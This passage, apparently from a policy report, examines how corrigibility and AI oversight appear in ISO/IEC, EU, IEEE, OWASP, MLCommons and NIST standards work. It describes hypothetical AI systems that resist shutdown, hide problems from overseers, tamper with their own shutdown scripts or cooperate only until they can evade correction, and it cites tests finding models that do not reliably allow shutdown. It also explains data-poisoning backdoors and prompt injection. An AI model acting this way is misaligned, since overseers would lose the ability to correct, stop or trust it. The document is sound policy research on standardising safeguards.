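| Demand in Soares and colleagues | Nearest material in ISO/IEC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist correction and shutdown | The system can accept and carry out instructions | The system may act earlier to keep anyone from giving the instruction |
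| Do not deceive or manipulate | The system can show its state to the controller | The system may have a reason to show a false state |
| Repair broken safety measures or report them | A communication failure is listed as a cause of lost control | The system itself has no duty to report or repair anything |
| Keep successors and new subsystems correctable | A clause sets requirements for systems that go on learning in use | No heading covers systems that build other systems |

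An engineer applying TS 8200 checks whether an operator can intervene. Someone assessing corrigibility also checks whether the system has a reason to prevent intervention. They would usually reach the same verdict, because a system that ignores its stop button fails both assessments. They would disagree about a system that obeys every command but hides problems so that nobody intervenes.

TS 8200 hardly accounts for this case because it treats the AI as something that others operate. It states, based on the definition in the terminology standard, that "an AI system does not control itself". It describes a controllable system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control, and counts the second as an external agent. Corrigibility becomes a problem when the first can act on the second, for example when an AI agent has permission to edit the script that shuts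 it down.

One possible exception is ISO/IEC's definition of an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions. A note gives possible reasons, including interrupted communication, limited resources and "system defection". In ordinary English, "defection" means deserting one's side, which would aptly describe an AI system that turns against its operator. But the specification doesn't define the word, and the drafters may have meant a defect. The definition also concerns a system that *cannot* follow instructions, while a system that resists shutdown usually can follow them.

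Controllability is far along the five-step scale. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it, and TS 8200 has a clause of requirements, a set of controllability levels and a clause on verification that includes functional testing. It reaches the fifth step if the tests have pass marks, but the free preview ends before those clauses, and the full text costs CHF 159. Corrigibility reaches the second step at most, and only if "defection" has the meaning a safety researcher would want.

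### Article 14 and the European draft

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems and resist the tendency to trust its output too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

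The stop-button clause corresponds to the fourth step, a requirement without a test, because it sets no time limit or number of trials. A lawyer could reasonably argue that it already covers some resistance, since nobody can effectively interrupt dispatch software that restarts itself after every shutdown, whatever the cause. The argument is harder to make if the software would stop on command but reports that all is well so that nobody gives the command, because the provider has still supplied a working button. The overseer's ability to spot trouble would be a better legal basis for a complaint, although Article 14 does not explicitly cover a system that hides trouble on purpose.

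The law also gives duties to deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to VDE, a German engineering association, they must carry out the oversight measures and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. A hospital can only do this if the system it bought can be suspended, so deployers have good reason to want a clear requirement for providers.

JTC 21 first planned to cover human oversight in prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. It later moved human oversight to a separate part, which ISS, the Serbian standards body, still listed in March 2026 as covering both transparency and human oversight. By August, human oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which lists the draft's contents, groups the headings "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition" under functional requirements for intervention.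 These headings follow Article 14 almost word for word.

Other headings go beyond the Act's wording. One covers the time available for a reaction, and another covers what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it might be for software that decides in milliseconds. The measures range from reviewing decisions afterwards to continuous monitoring. The list has a heading for testing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but none for testing the stop function. DIN's list doesn't mention resistance, deception or corrigibility either. The clauses under "Safe state transition" could still contain a test, but judging by the headings alone, the stop function is on the fourth step.

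More is known about who worked on this draft than on TS 8200. StandICT.eu lists three of its fellows as involved: Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai of France, both as convenors, and Eva Marečková of the Czech Republic. Comments were easy to submit. DIN sold the draft from €105.20 and accepted comments until 7 October 2026, while BSI let visitors read it and comment online. An archived copy of the BSI page shows four comments. More may have arrived later or by email, but a researcher who proposed a sentence about resistance would probably not have been competing with hundreds of other commenters.

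If the draft takes as long from the German enquiry to citation as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around the end of March 2027. Until then, providers can use guidance such as the human oversight guideline that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued pending the harmonised standards. Internationally, SC 42 is preparing a separate document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as "guidance", so it will probably consist mostly of recommendations.

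### Why corrigibility is hard to standardise

There is no agreed test for corrigibility. A laboratory can press a stop button 200 times and count the failures, but this measures only behaviour, and corrigibility also concerns the reasons behind it. Soares and colleagues point out that a system might cooperate only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Such a system would pass all 200 trials. Holtman could prove properties of his agent because he had written its goal himself, but nobody can yet read a comparable goal out of a large language model.

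The researchers' caution is another obstacle. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button as a toy model, not as a design for real products. They thought it quite likely that their framework would look nothing like the one researchers eventually settle on. A drafter who proposed their conditions as requirements would be asking companies to implement something the researchers themselves had called unsolved. The other experts could easily refuse by citing the Commission's definition of the state of the art.

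A defender of the existing approach could add that a general requirement to allow intervention is enough for most current products. Software that sorts job applications, for example, cannot reach its own off switch and has no plan that a shutdown would interrupt. The corrigibility literature supports this. Soares and colleagues call it straightforward to make simple agents stop at the press of a button, and *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* gives the example of self-driving cars, whose designers can put the emergency switch beyond the system's reach. For such products, a clause on the system's reasons would add paperwork without improving safety.

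The reply is much weaker for AI agents that can run code, use other people's computers or start copies of themselves. Recent tests have found models that do not reliably allow themselves to be shut down. A committee could address this without waiting for a theory of corrigibility by adding a clause such as this invented example: "The provider shall ensure that the AI system cannot modify, disable or delay the components that shut it down." An auditor could check this by inspecting the system's permissions and trying to get round them. The clause would not cover an agent that persuades its operator not to shut it down.

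## Individual members at the IEEE and its standard on fail-safe design

A researcher normally needs a nomination from a national body to propose a clause like that in a European or international working group. The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, does not require one. Under the principle that IEEE (2023) calls "direct participation", any individual or organisation in the world may submit a proposal directly to the peers who decide on it.

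### One person, one vote

In an IEEE project with individual membership, each person earns a vote in the working group by attending meetings and can lose it by missing them. IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires each group to put its own procedures in writing and have the standards committee above it approve them.

Suppose a group meets online for two hours a month and gives a vote to anyone who attends half the meetings. A member who attends six meetings a year and prepares for two hours before each one needs 24 hours a year to keep the vote, compared with 160 for the five-person firm's committee work in Europe.

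The working group's votes settle the draft, but a separate ballot decides whether it becomes a standard. People sign up for the ballot individually and need not have attended any meetings. They normally have to belong to the IEEE Standards Association, the part of the IEEE that runs this work, or pay a fee for the ballot. At least 75% of those who signed up must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the "yes" and "no" votes must be "yes". Someone who votes "no" can state what change would satisfy them, and the group has to consider it. An independent researcher can therefore vote on the final text, whereas only national bodies can at CEN and CENELEC.

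The IEEE also runs company-based projects, in which each member organisation has one vote. A company that sends ten engineers to a project with individual membership can collect ten votes, while an independent researcher has one. In a company-based project, the company would have only one vote, but the researcher would have none without an organisation that had paid to join.

### The committee on artificial general intelligence

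In 2016, the IEEE launched the Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. That December, the programme published the first draft of its main document, *Ethically Aligned Design*. More than a hundred people had contributed to the draft through committees. One committee dealt with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at many kinds of task) and superintelligence. According to its published description, this subject was chosen because of worries about losing control of such systems, aligning them with human values and letting them improve themselves. The person who suggested the committee isn't named in the description.

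Both co-chairs came from non-profits that work on the risks of advanced AI. Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer of MIRI, the institute behind the original paper on corrigibility. Richard Mallah directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute and also worked for the software company Cambridge Semantics. The other four members included the computer scientists Bart Selman of Cornell University and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. The Future of Life Institute (2019) still described Bourgon as a co-chair in January 2019.

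Mallah also chaired the programme's committee on autonomous weapons and sat on its executive committee. Bourgon also sat on the committee on building values into AI systems, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

Safety non-profits thus had a much stronger position here than in JTC 21. One reason may be that the document imposed no duties on anyone, so companies had little cause to fight over its wording. Commenting was also easy, since anyone could send an email until 6 March 2017, a period almost as long as a 12-week European enquiry. The programme promised to publish the comments.

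### What the 2016 draft asked for

The committee worried mainly about unintended behaviour, which could arise if a team described a system's goal incorrectly or if the system met conditions unlike those it was trained in. The committee also cited arguments that sufficiently capable systems will acquire resources and protect themselves unless their goals explicitly discourage it. It expected such problems to become more dangerous as systems became more capable.

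The IEEE draft recommended that all AI research teams contribute to safety research, make their systems' reasoning understandable to operators, build secure environments for testing, and ensure that systems "fail gracefully" in unexpected situations. It also recommended that they make AI systems corrigible "in the sense of Soares et al. (2015)". Corrigibility had gone from a workshop paper to an IEEE draft in less than two years.

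The committee's short explanation of the term covers only the first of the paper's four minimum requirements, that a system tolerate or assist correction and shutdown. It leaves out repairing safety measures and keeping successors correctable. The committee addressed manipulation separately, in its advice to make systems "safe by design". Its example of a system that is not safe by design is one that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because of restrictions on what it can do. The committee still wanted teams to use restrictions, monitors and tripwires as a backup.

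The committee also warned that safety is hard to add later, citing the C programming language as an example. Its designers marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This saved memory, but it left programs open to a kind of attack that was still among the most common and damaging in 2016. Similarly, a team that chooses a method of building AI without thinking about correction may find it very difficult to switch methods later.

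One of the committee's recommendations was close to a procedure for organisations developing very capable systems. They were to set up review boards and agree in advance which events would trigger a special review. The committee's examples were a system that far exceeds expectations, one that rapidly improves itself, and one that shows "a failure of corrigibility". A company could adopt this rule without knowing how to build a corrigible system, but it would still have to decide what counts as such a failure.

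*Ethically Aligned Design* is not a standard, so nobody can claim conformity with it. If it were one, the fifth goal would be a recommendation, which is the third of the five steps. In the 2017 summary of the second draft, the IEEE said that the document's recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and did not represent its position.

### Seven years from project to standard

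The Global Initiative also wanted to supply recommendations for formal IEEE standards. By December 2016, it could point to three approved projects, on ethical concerns in system design, transparency and data privacy. P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, followed six months later. (The "P" stands for a project that has not yet produced a standard.)

The dates below come from the standard's official page (IEEE, 2024) and from *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short guide by the working group's chair, Wallace, to the literature the group used.

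| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2017 | The IEEE authorises the project |
| December 2022 | The group has a first formal list of 263 sources to help it review drafts |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | The ballot takes place |
| 20 May 2024 | The IEEE's standards board approves the text |
| 5 July 2024 | The IEEE publishes it as IEEE 7009-2024 |

The standard took just over seven years to develop, a year more than the Commission's average for a European standard. A project with open membership can evidently still be slow, especially when volunteers write the text. Kenneth Wallace chaired the group when the standard was published. The IEEE's Reliability Society sponsored the project jointly with a committee of the IEEE Computer Society, so the standard came out of both reliability and software engineering.

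A fail-safe delivery robot, for example, pulls over and waits if its camera breaks. According to the public abstract, IEEE 7009 sets out a baseline of "specific methodologies and tools" for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. The standard is meant to help developers, users and regulators design these mechanisms in a robust, transparent and accountable way.

StandICT.eu's catalogue has a longer abstract for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. This abstract also describes clear procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a system that does badly. The scope that IEEE (2024) published with the finished standard omits the procedures and instructions. The group may have dropped them during those seven years, or the IEEE may only have shortened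 the description.

The difference affects the standard's place on the five-step scale. Wallace describes IEEE 7009 as a "requirement-based framework", which puts fail-safe design on the fourth step. If the final text kept the tests and sets a passing result, fail-safe design is on the fifth. Neither abstract mentions corrigibility, so they give no reason to place it on any step.

### Did the safety committee's ideas lead to the standard?

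The committee and the standard belong to the same programme. Wallace counts IEEE 7009 among the Global Initiative's standards, and *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) calls the series of projects that includes it a cornerstone of the initiative. The timing is also consistent with a link between them, but it doesn't show which person or committee proposed the standard. The Global Initiative had planned a meeting in Austin, Texas, for 5 and 6 June 2017, and the IEEE authorised P7009 nine days after the meeting was due to end. The proposal was probably written before the meeting.

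In content, P7009 most closely matches the committee's fourth goal, that systems fail gracefully. Farrell and colleagues name three sources of failure: stresses in the environment, a system's inadequate model of that environment, and worn components. The second resembles the committee's concern about unfamiliar conditions. However, engineers designed fail-safe machines long before anyone worried about artificial general intelligence, so P7009 could have arisen without the committee.

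Comparing names doesn't establish a link either. None of the eight people who wrote the 2022 paper, including Wallace, was on the safety committee's 2016 membership list. Members of that committee could still have proposed the project or joined it early.

To find relevant literature, the working group searched a larger collection with 40 terms, including shortened forms of "fail-safe", "anomaly", "recover" and "robust". The terms did not include "corrigible", "shutdown" or "interrupt", although broad ones such as "safe" could have turned up papers on those subjects. The *7009X Evidence Base* (2024) makes public the resulting list, which had by then grown to 505 sources. Of these, 72% were systematic reviews, which summarise many earlier studies. A search method that yields mostly reviews is unlikely to favour a young subject like corrigibility, on which there were few studies to summarise.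 Wallace also warns that a source on the list did not necessarily influence the standard, so even finding the 2015 paper there would be weak evidence that it did.

The available documents therefore show that the safety committee and P7009 were part of the same programme and dealt with related subjects, but not that the committee influenced P7009. If it did, it was probably through the idea of graceful failure.

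The delivery robot's camera might work perfectly, but the robot might still drive away from an employee trying to switch it off, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its round. No component would have failed, so a mechanism that responds only to faults would do nothing. A broader definition of failure, as any unacceptable departure from what the designers intended, would include this behaviour. The group's search terms "deviate", "violate" and "unacceptable" suggest that it at least looked beyond broken parts. But a robot able to avoid its off switch might also be able to disable the fail-safe mechanism. This is why the 2016 committee wanted designers to deal with a system's incentives first and treat such mechanisms as a backup.

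### Easy to join, optional to follow

IEEE 7009 is open to contributors, and Wallace points out that it is free to read through the IEEE's GET Program. DIN's website lists the standard (IEEE, 2024) from €73.90, so it makes sense for a small firm to look for the free copy first.

The standard's legal position is weaker, since following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The abstract mentions regulators as intended users, but neither the IEEE's page nor Wallace's guide names a law, regulator or certification scheme that relies on the standard. Some may still do so, since an authority can refer to a standard without telling the IEEE. A voluntary standard can also matter through contracts, for instance if a hospital requires the suppliers of its delivery robots to follow it. But no one has yet shown that IEEE 7009 has much practical effect.

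Taking part in JTC 21 requires a nomination and far more time than working in an IEEE group, but companies have a legal reason to follow its standards. In an IEEE group, a researcher can draft text and vote on it, but companies can ignore the result. The IEEE may still be the better place to start for an idea such as corrigibility, which has no agreed test. A group there could work out a clause and try it on real products. Someone could later take the clause to a committee whose standards companies have more reason to follow, though it would still need supporters there.

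The P7009 group may offer such an opportunity. Wallace reports that it has begun extending the standard, and the search terms for this work include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident". Records of AI agents that evaded a shutdown would fit that subject well. The IEEE authorised a further project by the group on 12 November 2024, but its page for IEEE 7009 lists no active project, so it is unclear whether the work continues. The group is open to anyone interested, and a newcomer could ask about the project on its public mailing list.

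## Open communities that supply draft text: OWASP and MLCommons

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to protecting AI systems from attack. Its *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". Contributors propose changes on GitHub, a website where people develop software together, and the organisers take the material to the standards committees. Contributors don't have to attend meetings, whereas members of an IEEE working group must do so to keep their vote.

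Rob van der Veer, a security specialist based in the Netherlands, started the OWASP AI Exchange guide in October 2022 within OWASP, the volunteer group for software security. The guide now has over 300 pages and more than 170 authors, according to its *0. AI Security Overview*, but it credits only 83 people by name, from 25 countries. Some of them work for large companies such as OpenAI, IBM and Accenture, some work for small firms, and many give no employer. Their contributions can be quite narrow. Dmytro Negodiuk of Negodiuk LLC, for example, added a way to carry out an AI agent's irreversible actions in stages.

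### From one seat to a liaison

At first, van der Veer took the text to JTC 21 himself. He represented the Netherlands in its Working Group 5, which writes the AI Act's cybersecurity standard and follows work on a related international standard, ISO/IEC 27090. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2024) wrote that OWASP's involvement depended entirely on him, and that the committee did not always take OWASP's role seriously because it is not an official standards organisation.

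OWASP therefore applied for a liaison in January 2024, and the European countries approved it in a six-week vote. OWASP pays about $700 a year for each working group it joins, and van der Veer can now bring colleagues to the meetings or send a substitute. He expected the committee to stop treating the material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing".

The fee covers the whole community. The Exchange's list credits 17 people with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026, when the draft was in public enquiry, so the fee comes to about $41 per reviewer. Eleven of the reviewers are in the United States or Nigeria, where no national body belongs to CEN or CENELEC. The liaison let them comment, because liaison organisations can submit comments on an enquiry draft, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. He counts 17 organisations with liaison or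 partner status in JTC 21.

OWASP also needed the right to assign the text to CEN and CENELEC, but dozens of people had written parts of the guide. Without a common licence, OWASP might have had to ask each of them for permission. The Exchange avoids this by releasing everything under CC0, a licence that lets anyone reuse the text without permission or credit. The AI Standards Lab put its catalogue entries in the public domain for the same reason.

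### Seventy pages in a draft of 57

The Exchange claims to have contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, the European draft on AI cybersecurity, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board in February 2025 that the Exchange's security framework had gone into both, and that the working group had approved the European text for consultation. He had an obvious reason to present the contribution as a success, and he also proposed a press release with the message that "OWASP leads the way in pragmatic AI standards and guidelines".

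The standards bodies' public documents don't confirm the 70-page figure. The foreword of the European draft, in the free sample on iTeh, names JTC 21 and Working Group 5 but no individual or liaison organisation. According to DIN, the whole draft has 57 pages, including the contents list and several pages of definitions, many of them from EU law. The committee can't have adopted all 70 pages in full, so "contributed" probably means "submitted".

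The text probably also changed a lot afterwards. The consultation began on 7 February 2025, the same month Commission officials found problems with the committee's drafts. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) dates the start of the public enquiry to 7 May 2026, 15 months after the consultation began and more than eight months after the due date.

SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security, began work on the international standard in 2022. ISO27001security, a website about these standards, describes a draft with about a page of advice on each threat, covering its consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. The committee would have had to condense 70 pages heavily to fit that format. ISO and IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026, according to *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), a record from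 ISS, the Serbian standards body. ANSI's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the earlier draft as guidance. If that is still true of the final text, its advice is on the third of the five steps at most.

Van der Veer's position is better evidence of influence than the page count. His employer, Software Improvement Group, describes him as the elected co-editor of prEN 18282, a role that gives him direct influence over the wording.

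### Data poisoning, from web page to draft standard

Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraudulent payments. An attacker gets into the training data and labels payments of one amount as honest, so the finished model lets those payments through. This is a form of data poisoning that OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* calls a backdoor. It is hard to find because testers mostly use normal cases and are unlikely to try that amount. The other form, sabotage, makes the model perform badly on ordinary inputs and is easier to notice.

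All three definitions below begin with an attacker who manipulates data. The rest of the wording is very similar.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | "data that the model uses to learn, in order to affect the algorithm's behavior" |
| ISO/IEC 27090, 2025 draft | "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour" |
| prEN 18282, 2026 draft | "data used to train the model, affecting the AI system's behaviour" |

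The European draft names the ISO/IEC draft as its source and lists the drafters' changes, so readers can see the ISO/IEC wording for free. Like the Exchange, it gives "causative attack" as a second name for data poisoning.

The Exchange's sentence and the ISO/IEC definition are so similar that one probably came from the other, or both from the same person, but the wording doesn't show who borrowed from whom. SC 27 started its project in the same year that van der Veer started the guide, and he has worked on both. Anyone can check GitHub's edit history to see when the sentence first appeared in the guide, but SC 27's early working drafts are not public.

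The European change also affects the meaning. In the first two versions the attacker wants to change the system's behaviour, but in the third the behaviour actually changes, so a failed attempt might not count. However, the draft defines an attack as an "attempt", which suggests that a failed one would count. A volunteer could write a comment on a detail like this in an evening.

Data poisoning is high on the five-step scale. The European draft defines it, and an annex gives examples of AI-specific threats. One clause covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Another, on testing requirements, has the headings "Poisoning resistance testing" and "Acceptance criteria". SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026), an announcement by the Finnish standards body, describes the draft as specifying requirements, which puts data poisoning on the fourth step. It is on the fifth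 if the acceptance criteria set a passing result rather than leaving that to the provider. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", providers can use another one and justify it in their technical documentation.

OWASP deserves little credit for how far the concept of data poisoning got, because Article 15 of the AI Act names it and lists the same five kinds of measure, so JTC 21 had to cover it. The volunteers could supply the technical detail, such as a check for training examples that differ statistically from the rest. The Exchange also lists the existing standards that cover each of its measures and marks several measures as not yet covered by ISO/IEC, so a drafter can see where new text is needed.

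In prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system instructions that make it misbehave. The European draft devotes much less space to it than to data poisoning. In the contents list, all the threats related to generative AI share about one page with no subheadings, while data poisoning has about two pages and five subheadings. The draft defines a direct form of prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions in, and an indirect form, where the attacker hides them in something the system will read, such as a web page. It cites no source for either definition.

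The draft deals with attacks by malicious third parties, so it mostly doesn't cover resistance to shutdown. If an attacker poisoned the ambulance dispatch software's training data so that the software ignored its stop button, the provider would have to deal with that as a security problem, but the same failure would probably be out of scope if it arose in training without an attacker.

The Exchange also focuses on threats to AI systems, but it has begun to cover what agents themselves do. Contributor Zachary Satterly added a measure for isolating agents, citing the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as an example. A researcher could propose a measure to the Exchange against agents that tamper with their own shutdown script. The text would be public, and a committee with a broader scope could copy it.

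### MLCommons and the testing of language models

MLCommons, a US non-profit consortium, mainly contributes its experience in testing. It began with AI performance benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, and now also has a safety benchmark called AILuminate. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that AILuminate tests a language model with over 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard.

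MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* defines types of users who might write hazardous prompts and sorts the prompts into a taxonomy. Under the standard, testers enter the prompts into the AI model being tested and record its answers. Other AI models, called evaluators, then judge whether each answer violates the guidelines.

The result depends heavily on the evaluators. For illustration, suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 1% of 24,000 prompts, or 240. If the evaluators catch all of these but wrongly flag 2% of the other 23,760 answers, they add about 475 false alarms. The report would show a violation rate of about 3%, three times the true rate. Two laboratories could therefore use the same prompts and reach different verdicts. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring laboratories to check and report their evaluators' errors.

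MLCommons is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a technical specification that James Gealy of SaferAI edits. The specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, covers generative AI systems that take text and produce text. It is to contain requirements and guidance on assessing the quality of these systems, including their safety, with methods such as red teaming, and on analysing, interpreting and documenting the results. It would therefore standardise how people test and report, but its scope doesn't mention a score that a model must reach.

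The specification probably shouldn't include the actual prompts either. Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (2023) points out that openly available test prompts may already be in models' training data, often by accident, so a model could do well because it had seen the test. This makes the fifth step harder to reach, because developers can train for a test that anyone can repeat exactly.

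ISO lists 42119-8 as an approved work item with a working-group draft, which national bodies still have to comment and vote on. ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3 already cite MLCommons' benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons announced this under the heading "MLCommons Benchmarks Are Now in ISO Standards", but being cited as an example is only the second step, and a company can conform to these standards without running the AILuminate benchmark.

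Citing a benchmark also raises fewer copyright problems than copying text, because the committee doesn't need to own what it cites. MLCommons argues that citing open benchmarks lets start-ups use the same tests as large companies without paying licence fees. The start-ups would still have to pay for computing and staff time.

Small contributors can join MLCommons' AI Risk and Reliability working group without going through a national body. The group develops the benchmarks and feeds its experience into the ISO work. For anyone who wants to work on the standard directly, MLCommons recommends going through a national body. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes an open development process and has more than 20 authors.

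Large companies have other ways to influence the benchmark. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* credits sponsors with making its safety benchmarks possible. Google, which publicly backed the effort in 2023, develops the kind of language models that AILuminate tests. Such a company has useful expertise, but also an interest in which answers count as violations. Because membership is open, an independent researcher who has the time can argue against a lenient rule.

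Testing a model's text answers is of limited use for assessing corrigibility. A model might write that it would accept being shut down, then act differently when it controlled a computer. A tester would have to give it that control and try to stop it, which is beyond the scope of 42119-8. The preliminary work item on AI safety that Gealy leads might be a better place to propose such a test.

### What the donors give up

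Ready-made text is attractive to a committee that is behind schedule, especially if only a few members do the writing. NIST's Zero Drafts are based on a similar idea. But the committee can cut or rewrite what it receives, and OWASP has no vote, so it would have to persuade national delegations to object to any changes.

The people who donated the text may also have to buy the documents that contain it. DIN sold the European draft from €149.80. It sold the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 from €74.40 (DIN, *Cybersecurity*, 2025) and the final draft from €233.60 (DIN, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). OWASP's guide remains free, and its volunteers plan to add the research they did for the European standard. A small firm can use the guide to improve its security, but it would need the standard to check whether it conforms.

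Van der Veer also has several roles at once. A conference biography from OWASP describes him as its official liaison with CEN and CENELEC, co-editor in Working Group 5 and chief AI officer of Software Improvement Group, where he works with organisations on AI and security. According to EXIN's *Bio* (2026), he also helped develop the course material and exam for EXIN's AI security certification. A demanding standard could bring more business to firms that sell advice or training. Van der Veer lists these roles openly, and nothing in the public record suggests that he has shaped the text to favour his employer. The Exchange asks contributors to disclose their interest when they refer to tools or articles they are affiliated with. Unlike JTC 21, it also publishes a list of contributors, which names many of their employers.

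## Public comment and early drafts at the US standards institute

The US government also supplies standards committees with ready-made text through NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST coordinates federal agencies' work on AI standards and publishes voluntary guidelines such as the AI Risk Management Framework. Its staff also work on SC 42's projects. A NIST presentation lists contributions on terminology, red-teaming and reliability, and one staff member edits ISO/IEC 25870, which covers a common data format for reporting AI incidents.

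However, NIST does not adopt these standards or decide how the United States votes on them. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the country in SC 42. In their draft for NIST, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect the agency to be "just one voice among many" in both committees.

### From a topic to a zero draft

NIST announced its Zero Drafts project in March 2025, after hearing complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them. These problems are hard to solve together. NIST's approach is to collect outsiders' suggestions first and then give a committee a nearly complete text.

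NIST first offered four topics and asked which mattered most, how broad they should be and what existing work to build on. It chose public documentation and testing. The other two were a map of the concepts used to describe AI systems and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content. NIST set these aside but may return to them if it extends the pilot. For each chosen topic, NIST's staff write an outline and then a full draft, with a round of comments on each.

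| Stage | Documentation | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | September 2025 | July 2025 |
| Full draft | July 2026, with comments until 16 September | Not yet published at the end of July 2026 |
| Next step | A revision, possibly the final one, then INCITS/AI | A first full draft |

The documentation draft appeared 16 months after the project began. INCITS/AI still has to propose it to SC 42, and SC 42 has to accept it as a project, before the usual work of reaching consensus starts. How much time the project saves, if any, will depend on how much of the text SC 42 keeps.

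The draft explains how a company should document a dataset or model for the public. It makes recommendations about the process and uses fill-in templates to set requirements for the finished document. An assessor can compare a document with the template, but a company could meet the requirements by accurately describing a bad model.

Neither draft is a promising place for a shutdown test. The one on testing will give organisations a general framework and leave out specific methods. NIST also limits the project to topics with a "science-backed body of work". NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) explains that a standard written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. The plan sorts topics by how ready they are for standards, and lists methods for explaining AI models and arranging human-AI interaction among those that still need significant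 foundational work. Corrigibility would probably fall in the same group, because it has no agreed test.

### What an email can achieve

Anyone can read the documentation draft for free and comment by email. Amironesei and Dunietz accept marked-up copies, bulleted lists or letters, and especially welcome replacement wording. NIST makes submissions public and may acknowledge significant contributions. Researchers can therefore show later what they proposed, which Holtman and his collaborators could not do with their submissions to JTC 21.

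The main expense is staff time. Two working days would cost the five-person firm in the earlier example €960, the same as commenting in a European public enquiry. But NIST receives comments before any committee has agreed on the wording, so a comment could still realistically change the draft's structure.

Once NIST has submitted the text, only members of INCITS/AI can vote on the US position. INCITS charges its members an annual fee, but NIST doesn't give the amount in its description of the route, so a small firm should ask the committee for the current price and any discounts before planning to take part. If the committee met online for two hours a month and a member spent another two hours preparing, the work would cost €2,880 a year at €60 an hour. A fee equivalent to €1,000 would make up 26% of the total, compared with 8% in the European example, which included many more meetings and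 two trips abroad.

Commenting after the deadline may be a cheaper way to stay involved. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST may still consider such comments when it prepares its own contributions to the later standards work, but they don't promise that it will. NIST expects to contribute heavily, so a researcher outside the committee may get a point raised there. But NIST decides which points to take up, and the other members can reject them.

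### Who comments

NIST received 57 comments on the April 2024 draft of its plan for AI standards. The table sorts 37 of the commenters, 36 of them from a list that NIST published. The other is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO and announced that it had submitted a coordinated response on behalf of the standards community (ANSI, 2024).

| Type of commenter | Number | Examples |
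|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | 12 | Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, Credo AI |
| Trade associations and industry coalitions | 10 | Business Roundtable, TechNet |
| Non-profits and research institutes | 7 | World Privacy Forum, RAND |
| Individuals | 5 | Bob Marcus, Olu Oniyinde |
| Others | 3 | ANSI, a group of 14 US states |

Companies and their associations sent 22 of the 37 comments, or 59%. Their share of all 57 could be anywhere from 39% to 74%, depending on how many of the other 20 commenters came from industry. Several of the companies are small, including Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety. The non-profits include the campaign group Control AI. People with safety concerns can clearly submit comments, but a count of senders doesn't show whose comments NIST acted on.

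### Following comments into the text

A reader has to compare a comment with the next draft to see whether the comment had any effect. This can be done with NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful AI models to cause deliberate harm. NIST's AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The Center for AI Policy, a small US advocacy group, commented on both, beginning with its *Response to NIST AI 800-1 Draft* (2024).

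The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the group's earlier feedback, including more detail on when to take each measure during a model's life. Another non-profit, IAPS, had asked for something similar. Its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* proposed rearranging all seven objectives to follow a model from pre-training assessment to post-incident analysis. Either comment could have prompted the added detail, or NIST's staff may have planned it anyway.

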